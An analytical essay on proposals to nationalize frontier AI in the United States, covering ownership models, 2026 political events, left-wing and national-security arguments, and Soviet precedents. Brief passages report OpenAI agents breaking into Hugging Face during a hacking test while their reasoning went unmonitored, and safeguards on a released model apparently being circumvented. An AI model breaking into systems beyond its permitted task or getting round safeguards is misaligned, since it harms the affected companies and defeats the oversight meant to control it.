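# Soviet Precedents in the Debate over Nationalizing Frontier AI

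## What nationalizing frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, private companies do that work, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Nationalizing an industry ordinarily means taking it from private owners and giving it to the state, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947.

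Some socialists argue for nationalizing frontier AI in some form because firms competing for profit will neglect safety and keep the gains for their shareholders. Some national-security writers also argue for it, because a technology with such military uses cannot stay under the sole control of private managers. Critics of both groups point out that the Soviet Union had no private arms firms and still raced for weapons, concealed accidents and punished scientists who objected. How much this example proves depends on what "nationalization" means, and people use the word for very different arrangements.

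### Ownership, direction and checking

Who owns a project, who directs it and who checks it are separate questions. Ownership is legal title to a company's shares or assets, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), together with the claim on any profit. Direction is the power to decide what the staff build, how fast they build it, who may use it and when it is released. Checking is the power to inspect the work and report problems. It is independent oversight only if the project's managers do not fund the inspectors and cannot dismiss or overrule them.

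Governments have often held one of these powers without the others. In February 1942 American officials ordered car makers to switch from civilian cars to war production, but the firms remained privately owned. The Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but leaves its daily business to a board and managers, while a separate state agency inspects its offshore platforms for safety. The US government owned the site of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and set its programme, but the University of California employed the scientists under contract for six decades.

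The current debate about AI also separates ownership from direction. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats outright seizure of a company as the far end of a continuum, and says the real dispute is over who has custody of the models, who has access to them and who has the authority to release them. Those are mostly matters of direction, so looking only at who holds the shares misses most of what governments are already doing.

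### From a public stake to a centralized project

The forms under discussion run from a modest shareholding to a single state programme.

| Form | What changes hands | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| Public equity stake without votes | A share of the dividends and of any rise in value | The company's managers, as before |
| Public equity stake with votes or board seats | The same, plus a say in company decisions | Managers, subject to the public's representatives |
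| Soft nationalization | Control over use, security and release, through contracts, access rights and rules; the shares stay private | Managers and officials together |
| National laboratory | Staff, computers and models, which now belong to a public body | The public body, or a contractor that runs it |
| Centralized project | A country's whole frontier effort, which one government-directed programme absorbs or displaces | The government |

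"Hard nationalization" means that the state takes ownership of AI companies or replaces them with a public body. A national laboratory that works alongside private firms does not qualify. A centralized project usually involves hard nationalization, though a government could instead use contracts to combine private companies' work into one programme without taking ownership of them.

An option further down the table can give the state more ownership but less influence over safety. Half of a company's shares is far more ownership than soft nationalization ever transfers, but a public fund that only collects dividends has less influence over safety than an official who can block the release of a dangerous model. Voting rights make a large difference to a fund's influence. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes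 a commission that would use the public's voting shares to block harmful company decisions. OpenAI has also suggested a public wealth fund, but its stated purpose is to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

None of these forms determines who inspects the developer's work. A national laboratory could answer to an inspectorate that has its own budget and reports directly to the legislature, or to nobody outside the ministry that runs it. The same is true of a company in which the state holds half the stock. A government that expects dividends from a fast product launch may have a reason to inspect less closely.

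American officials already have some experience with the milder forms of nationalization. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chip maker Intel. Some of these stakes are "golden shares", which give their holder special rights such as a veto over certain decisions.

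### How the question reached mainstream politics in 2026

Early in the year, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The company had already put Claude into government and classified systems, and it supported lawful national-security work except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. According to The Cairo Review, they disagreed about who gets to draw the line between safe use and strategically necessary use. This dispute over who directs the technology made public a question that had mostly been confined to AI safety circles and classified policy discussions.

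Public ownership became part of the debate in the first week of June. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 1 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent and democratic socialist, posted a video proposing that the largest AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. On June 5 he told reporters that the government might take stakes in the AI companies.

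Lichtenberg summarizes reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had by then been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials for months. Altman also went to see Sanders. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that he told the senator he wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake.

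The three men agreed only loosely, since a socialist, a Republican president and a chief executive meant different things by a public stake. Their agreement still alarmed David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with Chinese-style social controls. Alex Karp, who runs the defence and data company Palantir, said that the people who wanted to nationalize the AI companies had momentum, and that too many of his peers thought nationalization could never happen.

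A quieter episode came closer to state control. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. The government then temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reporting cited by The Cairo Review suggests that Amazon's cloud business had alerted the officials. Many of the details remain classified or in dispute. It seems clear, however, that the government interrupted the availability of a leading product without holding shares in Anthropic or having a settled procedure for such a decision.

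Over the summer, the worry shifted towards the AI systems themselves. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks these events did more than any others to build support in Congress for action. He is not neutral, since he wants AI development slowed, but his account fits how the politics changed in the autumn.

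Democrats took both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, but AI was not the main issue. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* puts high prices, the Iran war and government corruption at the centre of voters' frustration, and Wiblin himself ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth issue. The clearest signal on AI came from local ballots, where voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. But opposition to a nearby data centre is weak evidence of who people think should own OpenAI. Supporters of public ownership did gain some allies. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, counts at least five winners backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, which favours public ownership of major industries.

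### Where matters stand in December 2026

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, according to the official record. Columbia Gorge News reported that the bill had no cosponsors a day later, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Bills do not carry over between Congresses, so if it has not passed by early January, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

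Sanders has recently emphasized limits on AI development rather than public ownership. In a Senate speech on December 2, he called AI a national emergency and said he looked forward to legislation that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare such an emergency, and treats the speech as a preview of what Democrats plan for January. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, describes a political strategy centred on human survival. A pause and a ban would limit what companies may build without changing who owns them. They belong to the debate about checking and directing AI companies, and someone who opposes state ownership could support both.

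A compulsory 50% stake with voting rights looks out of reach in the new Congress. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic legislation, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin counts at least 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and 250 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. The easiest arrangements to put in place are those Trump already favours or can make himself: a smaller stake by agreement with the companies, and further soft nationalization through contracts and orders. The government would need an entity to hold even a small stake. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) in February 2025, but the government had not set one up as of June 2026.

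Meanwhile, Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that private placements to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion, and that the offer price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

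A listed company is "public" only in the sense that anyone may buy its shares. Anthropic's listing gave the state no stake and no vote, but a government stake would now have a market price, and half the company would be worth about $750 billion at the offer price. A compulsory transfer of stock would now fall on ordinary savers as well as founders and early investors, which makes it harder to present as a levy on a few oligarchs.

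Listing also brings some outside scrutiny, since American securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and tell investors about material risks. That scrutiny is meant to protect shareholders, and nobody conducting it is responsible for testing whether a model is safe. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but the pledge comes from the person who directs the project, and a successor could drop it.

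### The Soviet programmes and the charges against them

A single hierarchy owned, directed and checked all Soviet weapons and nuclear work. The state owned every mine, reactor, factory and laboratory. In August 1945 Stalin put the atomic bomb project under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. From 1953 the deliberately bland-sounding Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the uranium mines, the plutonium plants and the institutes that designed the bombs, many of them in closed towns left off public maps. Other ministries ran missiles, aircraft and electronics in much the same way. The Communist Party's leadership set priorities and approved senior appointments, while security officers inside each institute controlled clearances and papers. State censors kept accidents and secret sites out of the newspapers, none of which were independent. An engineer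 could take a safety complaint up the chain of command, but if his superiors ignored him, he had no independent regulator, court or reporter to turn to.

Critics of nationalization bring three charges from this record:

- **It raced.** Soviet leaders built weapons at great speed and in enormous numbers with no shareholders pressing them to do so.
- **It hid risks.** When a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in 1957, officials kept the accident from the public for three decades.
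- **It suppressed dissent.** Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his place in weapons work after he criticized the arms race in an essay of 1968, and in 1980 the authorities banished him to the closed city of Gorky.

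## The left's case for public ownership

Many on the left blame the AI race on profit and expect public ownership to make developers more careful, which is why critics raise the Soviet record. People who accept this case for public ownership disagree about what the public should own and how that would change what developers do.

### Profit as the cause of the race

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) presented the profit-motive explanation, the claim that AI developers race mainly because firms compete for profit. He describes companies that rush to make their systems as powerful as possible, have no workable plan for understanding them, and skimp on safety to win market share. Many of the people involved accept that the result could be fatal. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of machine-learning researchers saw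 at least a 10% chance that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

Lovely attributes their persistence to the money at stake. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, his summary of the essay, sets out the argument. An AI that could do most jobs would be an employer's ideal worker, since it needs no wages or rest and cannot join a union. Each copy of a trained model would earn far more than it cost to run, so its owner would want to run as many as possible. The earnings would also make the owner harder to restrain. To the common suggestion that someone could simply unplug a dangerous system, Lovely replies that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier, because by then the system would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

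If he is right, good intentions are unlikely to last long in a company that depends on investors. The history of the two leading American developers fits that prediction. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI and presented their own laboratories as the trustworthy exception. Both companies then became corporate giants that protect their investors' interests.

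But the founders built new laboratories partly because they feared that someone worse would develop frontier AI first, and that fear is a reason to hurry even for someone who doesn't care about money. Public ownership would relieve the pressure from investors without removing that fear.

### Half the stock of every large AI company

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders argues that AI models were trained, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of people produced, so the resulting wealth should benefit everyone. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict that AI will devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

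His bill in the U.S. Senate would collect the stock as a tax paid in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's stake. The Treasury would receive the same proportion of each class of share, so founders could not reserve the shares with extra votes for themselves. Whenever the company issued more stock, including to its staff, it would owe the public an equal amount. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including makers of chips and advanced robots as well as model developers. A company like Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

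A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose the public's directors. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could successfully sue them for doing so. This protection is central to the plan because directors of American companies ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and a director who held back a profitable model for the public's sake might otherwise be sued.

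With exactly half the votes, the Commission could block anything that needs a majority, but it would need the support of some private shareholders to pass anything. This suits a body that mainly wants to block decisions, but managers make many decisions about training and release without a board or shareholder vote. The Commission might also lack the expertise to use its position. A U.S. Senate summary of the bill says one seat is reserved for expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI.

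Other supporters of public stakes care more about who makes the decisions than where the wealth came from. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that the real question is whether the public will have any meaningful influence over how a few companies remake work and public debate. They say Volkswagen and Renault have moved fewer jobs abroad because public bodies partly own them. But Volkswagen is a poor example of public ownership improving safety, because the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board while the company was fitting diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests.

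### Public laboratories

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders would rather have public institutions build AI themselves. In June, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) proposed a "public option" in which public bodies would develop and run models that private companies would have to match or beat to win business. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers trained on public supercomputers with properly licensed data. They say it far surpasses the leading American models in transparency but concede that it does not seriously compete with them on performance. A public model that is less capable than the leading ones can still give schools and agencies a more transparent alternative trained on properly licensed data, but it puts little pressure on companies racing to build the most capable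 system.

In August, Schneier and Sanders went further, proposing that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the companies will never be profitable, and divide each in two. The research side would resemble a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The computing side would become a utility with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. They expect the laboratories to behave differently once they no longer have to impress investors with ever-larger training runs. Scientists could cooperate instead of duplicating one another's work, and the government could limit training according to its cost and public benefit. The laboratories could also stop pursuing artificial general intelligence and concentrate on useful tools.

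The plan leaves other private developers in business. Schneier and Sanders would pay staff on civil-service terms and let dissatisfied employees go elsewhere. If Google or xAI still paid many times more, some of the best researchers would leave, and the race would continue without the public laboratories. The condition for the takeover also looks unlikely to be met for now, after Anthropic's record listing in November.

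An essay for left-wing organizers, also published in August, starts from safety. It blames the break-in at Hugging Face on negligence, because OpenAI had not monitored its agents' written reasoning and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The essay argues that free-market competition produces this carelessness and that the state must step in. It first proposes soft nationalization on the model of weapons contractors, under which officials would work inside the laboratories, watch what the staff do and stop anything dangerous. If that fell short, the law would allow only a publicly owned laboratory, chartered to serve the public, to develop frontier AI.

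An official inside the laboratory could intervene more directly than a shareholder vote could, by halting a training run or the internal use of an unreleased model before the company had a product to sell. The essay points out that New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, could not have prevented the summer's break-ins because it does not require companies to monitor the models they use internally. It also claims that some form of nationalization must come before any credible negotiation with China over a slowdown.

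### Confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take the AI companies without paying their owners. He made the case in a column for the news site Zeteo at the end of October, but many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. A few days later, Ackerman (2026) tried to correct them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. One reader had told him about the huge sums France paid the owners of the industries it nationalized in the 1980s, and he realized that others probably had the same model in mind.

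Ackerman treats AI as a question of sovereignty. He thinks a few untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction that is becoming part of the security state, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He is especially angry about a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which he says regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is an overstatement, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful, but it reflects his objection to companies helping to decide how much danger the public must accept. Confiscation would change how the companies behave by removing the men who now control them.

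Ackerman names the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal tool. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. It mostly allows the government to direct companies, and its original broad power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Confiscating a company as valuable as Anthropic would therefore need far more than an order under the act. Ackerman's larger purpose is to make the American left comfortable talking about taking industries from their owners, which does not require a workable statute.

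### Sharing wealth, taking control and slowing down

These writers want to share the wealth from AI, bring its development under democratic control, and slow it down, and they often write as if one measure would do all three. In one press release, Bernie Sanders's Senate office said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down" and promised a payment of more than $1,000 to everyone. The payment depends on the companies remaining enormously valuable, and a slowdown would probably reduce their value.

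The conflict could become strong because so much money is involved. The senator's office estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion in stock. The bill allows an annual payout of 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, or roughly $350 billion. If a long pause in AI development cut the value of the stock by a third, each person's payment would also fall by a third, and a family of four would lose more than $1,300 a year. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-backed fund for decades, and cutting it is politically dangerous. Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to restore it.

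The August essay's main objection to the senator's plan is that funding social programmes from AI companies' capital could make the country politically dependent on AI development, and so make it hard to pause that development even when the public interest requires it. The essay still favours redistributing some of the profits, perhaps by other financial means, but puts governing the technology first.

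Sanders and Schneier warned in June that a shareholder government would have reasons to weaken regulation, suppress competition and push AI into unsuitable uses. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public fund's stake in it would double too, and the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to a public stake because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in stock. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* cites a Financial Times report that Altman was in talks with President Trump about giving the government 5% of OpenAI. The August essay calls that offer a bribe, though the report of the talks does not establish that it was one.

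The free-market right shares this worry. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, reports the Cato Institute's objection that a government with a financial stake in the outcome is no longer a neutral referee.

Sanders and Schneier would use taxes to share the wealth and public AI to influence how companies behave. But taxes can create dependence too. Sanders and Schneier say that Norway's reliance on oil companies has held back its action on climate change, yet Norway takes most of those companies' profits in tax, so it would rely on oil even if it owned no shares. A tax on the energy that data centres use, one of the options they mention, would likewise bring in more money as AI grew. Norway limits its dependence better as an investor, because its sovereign wealth fund spreads its money across thousands of foreign companies. An American fund could do the same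 by selling its AI stock, but it would lose the votes that are supposed to give the public control.

The bill gives the Commission a financial interest in the AI boom, because its running costs would come out of the fund and financial solvency is one of the goals it must promote. A more serious obstacle to slowing down is the clause that bars the Commission from using its votes in two or more competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. A joint agreement to delay the next generation of models would very likely count as coordination. The Commission could press Anthropic and OpenAI separately to wait, but it could not assure either that the other would. On the left's own account, each company hurries because its rivals will not stop, so the clause rules out the most useful thing a common owner could do, which is to get them to slow down together.

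Ownership does give the state one reason for caution that private investors lack. A shareholder can lose only the price of the shares, while a government also has to deal with the damage from a disaster, and voters may punish it for allowing one. It is hard to know whether this would outweigh the appeal of a yearly cheque to every household, because the cheques arrive regularly and the disaster might never come.

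The senator has since faced this conflict himself. After the summer's hacking incidents, he wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg urging them to pause AI development. If Congress passed both his stock bill and a pause, the pause would probably shrink the payments to households.

### What the polls asked

The August essay claims that a supermajority of Americans support nationalizing AI. Its main evidence comes from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), an online report on a survey of 1,690 American adults between June 18 and 29. In the survey, 69% of respondents supported proposed legislation that would require AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans.

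Verasight asked a randomly chosen part of the sample a second version of the question, which named Senator Sanders. Among those respondents, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample. If each version went to about half the respondents, the margin for each was closer to 4 points, so the five-point overall gap between versions may be partly chance.

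Either figure is high for such a radical proposal, but the question was about a fund that holds stock, not a government agency running OpenAI, which is what many people would understand by nationalization. Even more respondents supported measures that leave ownership unchanged: 89% wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful models, and 81% wanted the government to have the authority to block a dangerous release. They were also wary of the government. When asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither.

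The essay also cites a poll in which 44% of Americans would give every citizen an equal share in AI and robots if these displaced vast numbers of workers. The figure probably comes from a poll of 12,000 Americans by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. According to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the firm asked people to imagine a world in which AI and robots did almost all paid work. More respondents chose equal shares for all citizens than any other form of ownership, and an even larger proportion wanted the companies to share their profits with the public. Ramamurti notes that the questions did not test specific policies. Both polls are better evidence that Americans want a share of the money than that they want the state to direct the research.

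### "That was not democratic ownership"

Supporters of public ownership argue that Soviet citizens owned the arms industry only on paper. They could not vote its directors out, read its accounts or sue it, and a few men made the decisions in secret. On this view, the Soviet ministries were more like today's AI companies than like a democratic public body. Wilkins and Tucker call China the extreme example of state capitalism and argue that nearly every country in Europe and Asia has a milder version. The senator's bill would make the Commission publish its votes every quarter, and Schneier and Sanders want open models and oversight by Congress, conditions that no Soviet ministry worked under.

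The reply is fair, but it changes what the left has to prove. If democratic control is what makes a project safe, critics can ask why the state needs to own anything, since a legislature can also impose inspection and publication requirements on private companies. The best answer is that an owner can block a plan without first proving that anyone broke a rule, and can review plans before they are carried out. Ownership can also remove private shareholders who would lobby against restrictions. These advantages are real, but they don't depend on the government being democratic.

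For many Americans, a more immediate worry than the Soviet Union is that nationalization would hand AI to Donald Trump. When Schneier posted the August plan on his blog, the first commenter asked whether he had looked at what the current administration was doing. The August essay responds to this worry by arguing that Trump already has this power. It cites the military's use of Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in strikes on Iran, and says the executive already decides whether any frontier model can exist and be used. It argues that the remaining choice is between building democratic institutions to govern AI and leaving it to the president alone. Wilkins and Tucker make a related complaint about the government's 10% stake in Intel, which the administration acquired with little or no public debate.

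These answers show that keeping the companies private does not keep AI out of Trump's hands, but public ownership could still give him more power than he has now. When the government interrupted the release of Fable 5, Anthropic could dispute the decision in public, and its managers still ran the company. A president who appointed the managers would face less resistance.

The senator's bill tries to limit that danger. The president could choose commissioners only from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate majorities, no more than four of the seven could belong to one party, and he could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The limit on dismissals may already have no force, because the August essay warns that *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case over the firing of a federal trade commissioner, gave the president full control over dismissing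 the heads of independent agencies. The essay concedes that a safe national project might first require adding justices to the Court, and suggests that the left has until 2028 to work out the design. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any public body that Congress created before then would begin its work under him.

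## The security case for state control

Most of the national-security writers who want the state in charge of frontier AI do not object to profit. They think a private company cannot protect its models from foreign spies, should not control something as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and will not risk slowing down while a rival is close behind. While the left wants to remove the pressure that drives the race, these writers mostly want the United States to win it by a wide enough margin that it can be careful near the end.

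### Two early proposals

Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, called for nationalization in a 2023 Politico essay that Portside republished as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He begins in 2014, when his laboratory was training a program on 14,000 faces. One evening, a colleague showed the program a photo of his eight-year-old son, whose face was not among them, and it ranked the father as the third-closest match. The engineer who had written the algorithm could not explain how it had done this.

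Jennings concludes that transparency rules would achieve little and that Congress could never update its safeguards fast enough. He thinks a pause would mostly help China, and he compares leaving AI to the market with Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He wants the federal government to take control of the most advanced models and put a commission of experts in charge.

A public commission could not explain the models either, and would only gain the power to decide whether anyone runs them, so the face-recognition story does not favour public owners over private ones. Jennings also says that Franklin Roosevelt temporarily nationalized parts of General Motors and other manufacturers during the war, but the government owned many of the new plants these firms ran, not the firms themselves. An opinion piece in The Hill argued against such proposals, citing as a warning the Atomic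 Energy Commission, which took over American nuclear work after the war. It called instead for light regulation and experiments driven by market demand. This argument is about innovation and does not address who should hold a technology that works as a weapon.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He expected frightening demonstrations, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies, to change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027. He compared this to Covid, when Congress spent trillions within weeks of officials dismissing the danger. He expected the leading companies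 to then merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner forecasts a project that Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. But Aschenbrenner says it need not involve literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Lockheed Martin. He presents the forecast as a description of what will happen, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He has since founded an investment fund on the same thesis, so he stands to gain if others come to share it. By December 2026 the AI companies had not merged and no such project existed, but his timeline allows another year or two.

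### Theft and command

A finished model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies them can use the model without repeating the work that produced it. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, conclude from interviews with more than 100 specialists that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They describe a scenario in which an American company nears superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, sabotages the company's further work and gives the copy to its own firms. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, so outsiders cannot check it, but they also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

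Companies could spend more on security, but some measures need a government. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. When he wrote, no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined foreign state takes the fourth or fifth level, which can require hiring only citizens, investigating their finances and families, and having them work in windowless rooms without their own phones. An American employer cannot legally turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it, and no company wants to accept such conditions while its competitors do not.

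The Energy Department already runs laboratories this way. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) recommends the department's model partly because it and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years. But in 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had stolen information on American warhead designs from the national laboratories, although experts disputed how much it had learned.

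Belfield also expects tighter security to hurt recruitment and slow research, and Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Tighter security helps a project compete with China only if preventing theft slows China more than the restrictions slow the project.

The argument about command starts with nuclear arsenals, which no country lets a company own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence and thinks the head of a private laboratory could use it to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, because these have checked the American state for centuries. He says the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in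 November 2023 and took him back within days.

Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so copying that arrangement would put one person in charge. Aschenbrenner suggests the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. Senate confirmation would limit who gets those jobs but would not restrict the orders the president gives them.

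### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Aschenbrenner also claims that a national project would be safer than competing companies. The reasoning, mostly from *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, runs as follows:

1. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress that would have taken years may take months.
2. Developers do not yet know how to control systems much more capable than people. At some point they may need to stop for, say, six months, or move much of their computing power to safety research.
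3. If China is two months behind, a six-month stop puts China four months ahead. If China is two years behind, the same stop leaves the United States 18 months ahead.
4. China could wipe out any lead by stealing the weights, so the government has to secure the work.
5. Competing American companies would find it hard to stop together, so the government has to bring them into one effort that can.

Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on its own development.

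The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to slow down and work on safety, and that the rival will not speed up in the meantime. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of one to three years could bring a military advantage as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours. For each month the project spends on safety, the government gives up a month of military advantage, which is the main reason it would have started the project.

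The government also has to know that it is ahead. Belfield points out that secrecy fed several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" and a Soviet fear of falling behind on biological weapons. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. A government that makes this mistake about AI will race as hard as if it had no lead.

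Aschenbrenner recognizes how hard it would be to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous. He imagines officials facing this choice just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is confident that startups would handle this worse than a government project, but not that a government project would handle it well.

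### Contracts, a single project or an alliance

Later in 2024 a group of AI governance researchers replied that Aschenbrenner had described an unlikely extreme. They predicted, rather than proposed, a course they called "soft nationalization". On their account, the government can choose from thirteen sets of measures, including safety oversight, limits on customers, security rules and share purchases, and it uses more of them as its worries grow. It takes over the companies only as a last resort, because they are enormous, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, and American officials have favoured private ownership for decades. The group also predicted that Washington would not slow AI development without an agreement that included China.

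One reader objected that this treated AI as an ordinary technology, and that officials who became frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. The researchers answered that politicians would probably take several years to become that frightened, and would use the milder measures in the meantime. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues more broadly against a takeover. Armies depend completely on electricity, steel and computers, yet the American government has mostly bought them from private companies, because nationalizing an industry is expensive and a state can keep its secrets and its technological lead without doing so.

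So far, events have fitted the soft version better. The Cairo Review expects American officials to demand reports and tests first, then a say over training runs and releases, and then classified development and priority access to hardware. Hard nationalization would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman said early in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought nationalization unlikely on the current path.

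A full-scale government project still has official support. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether this is wise and asks how to make it less dangerous. She notes that the government might not have to seize any companies. It could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although experts disagree about whether the act allows this.

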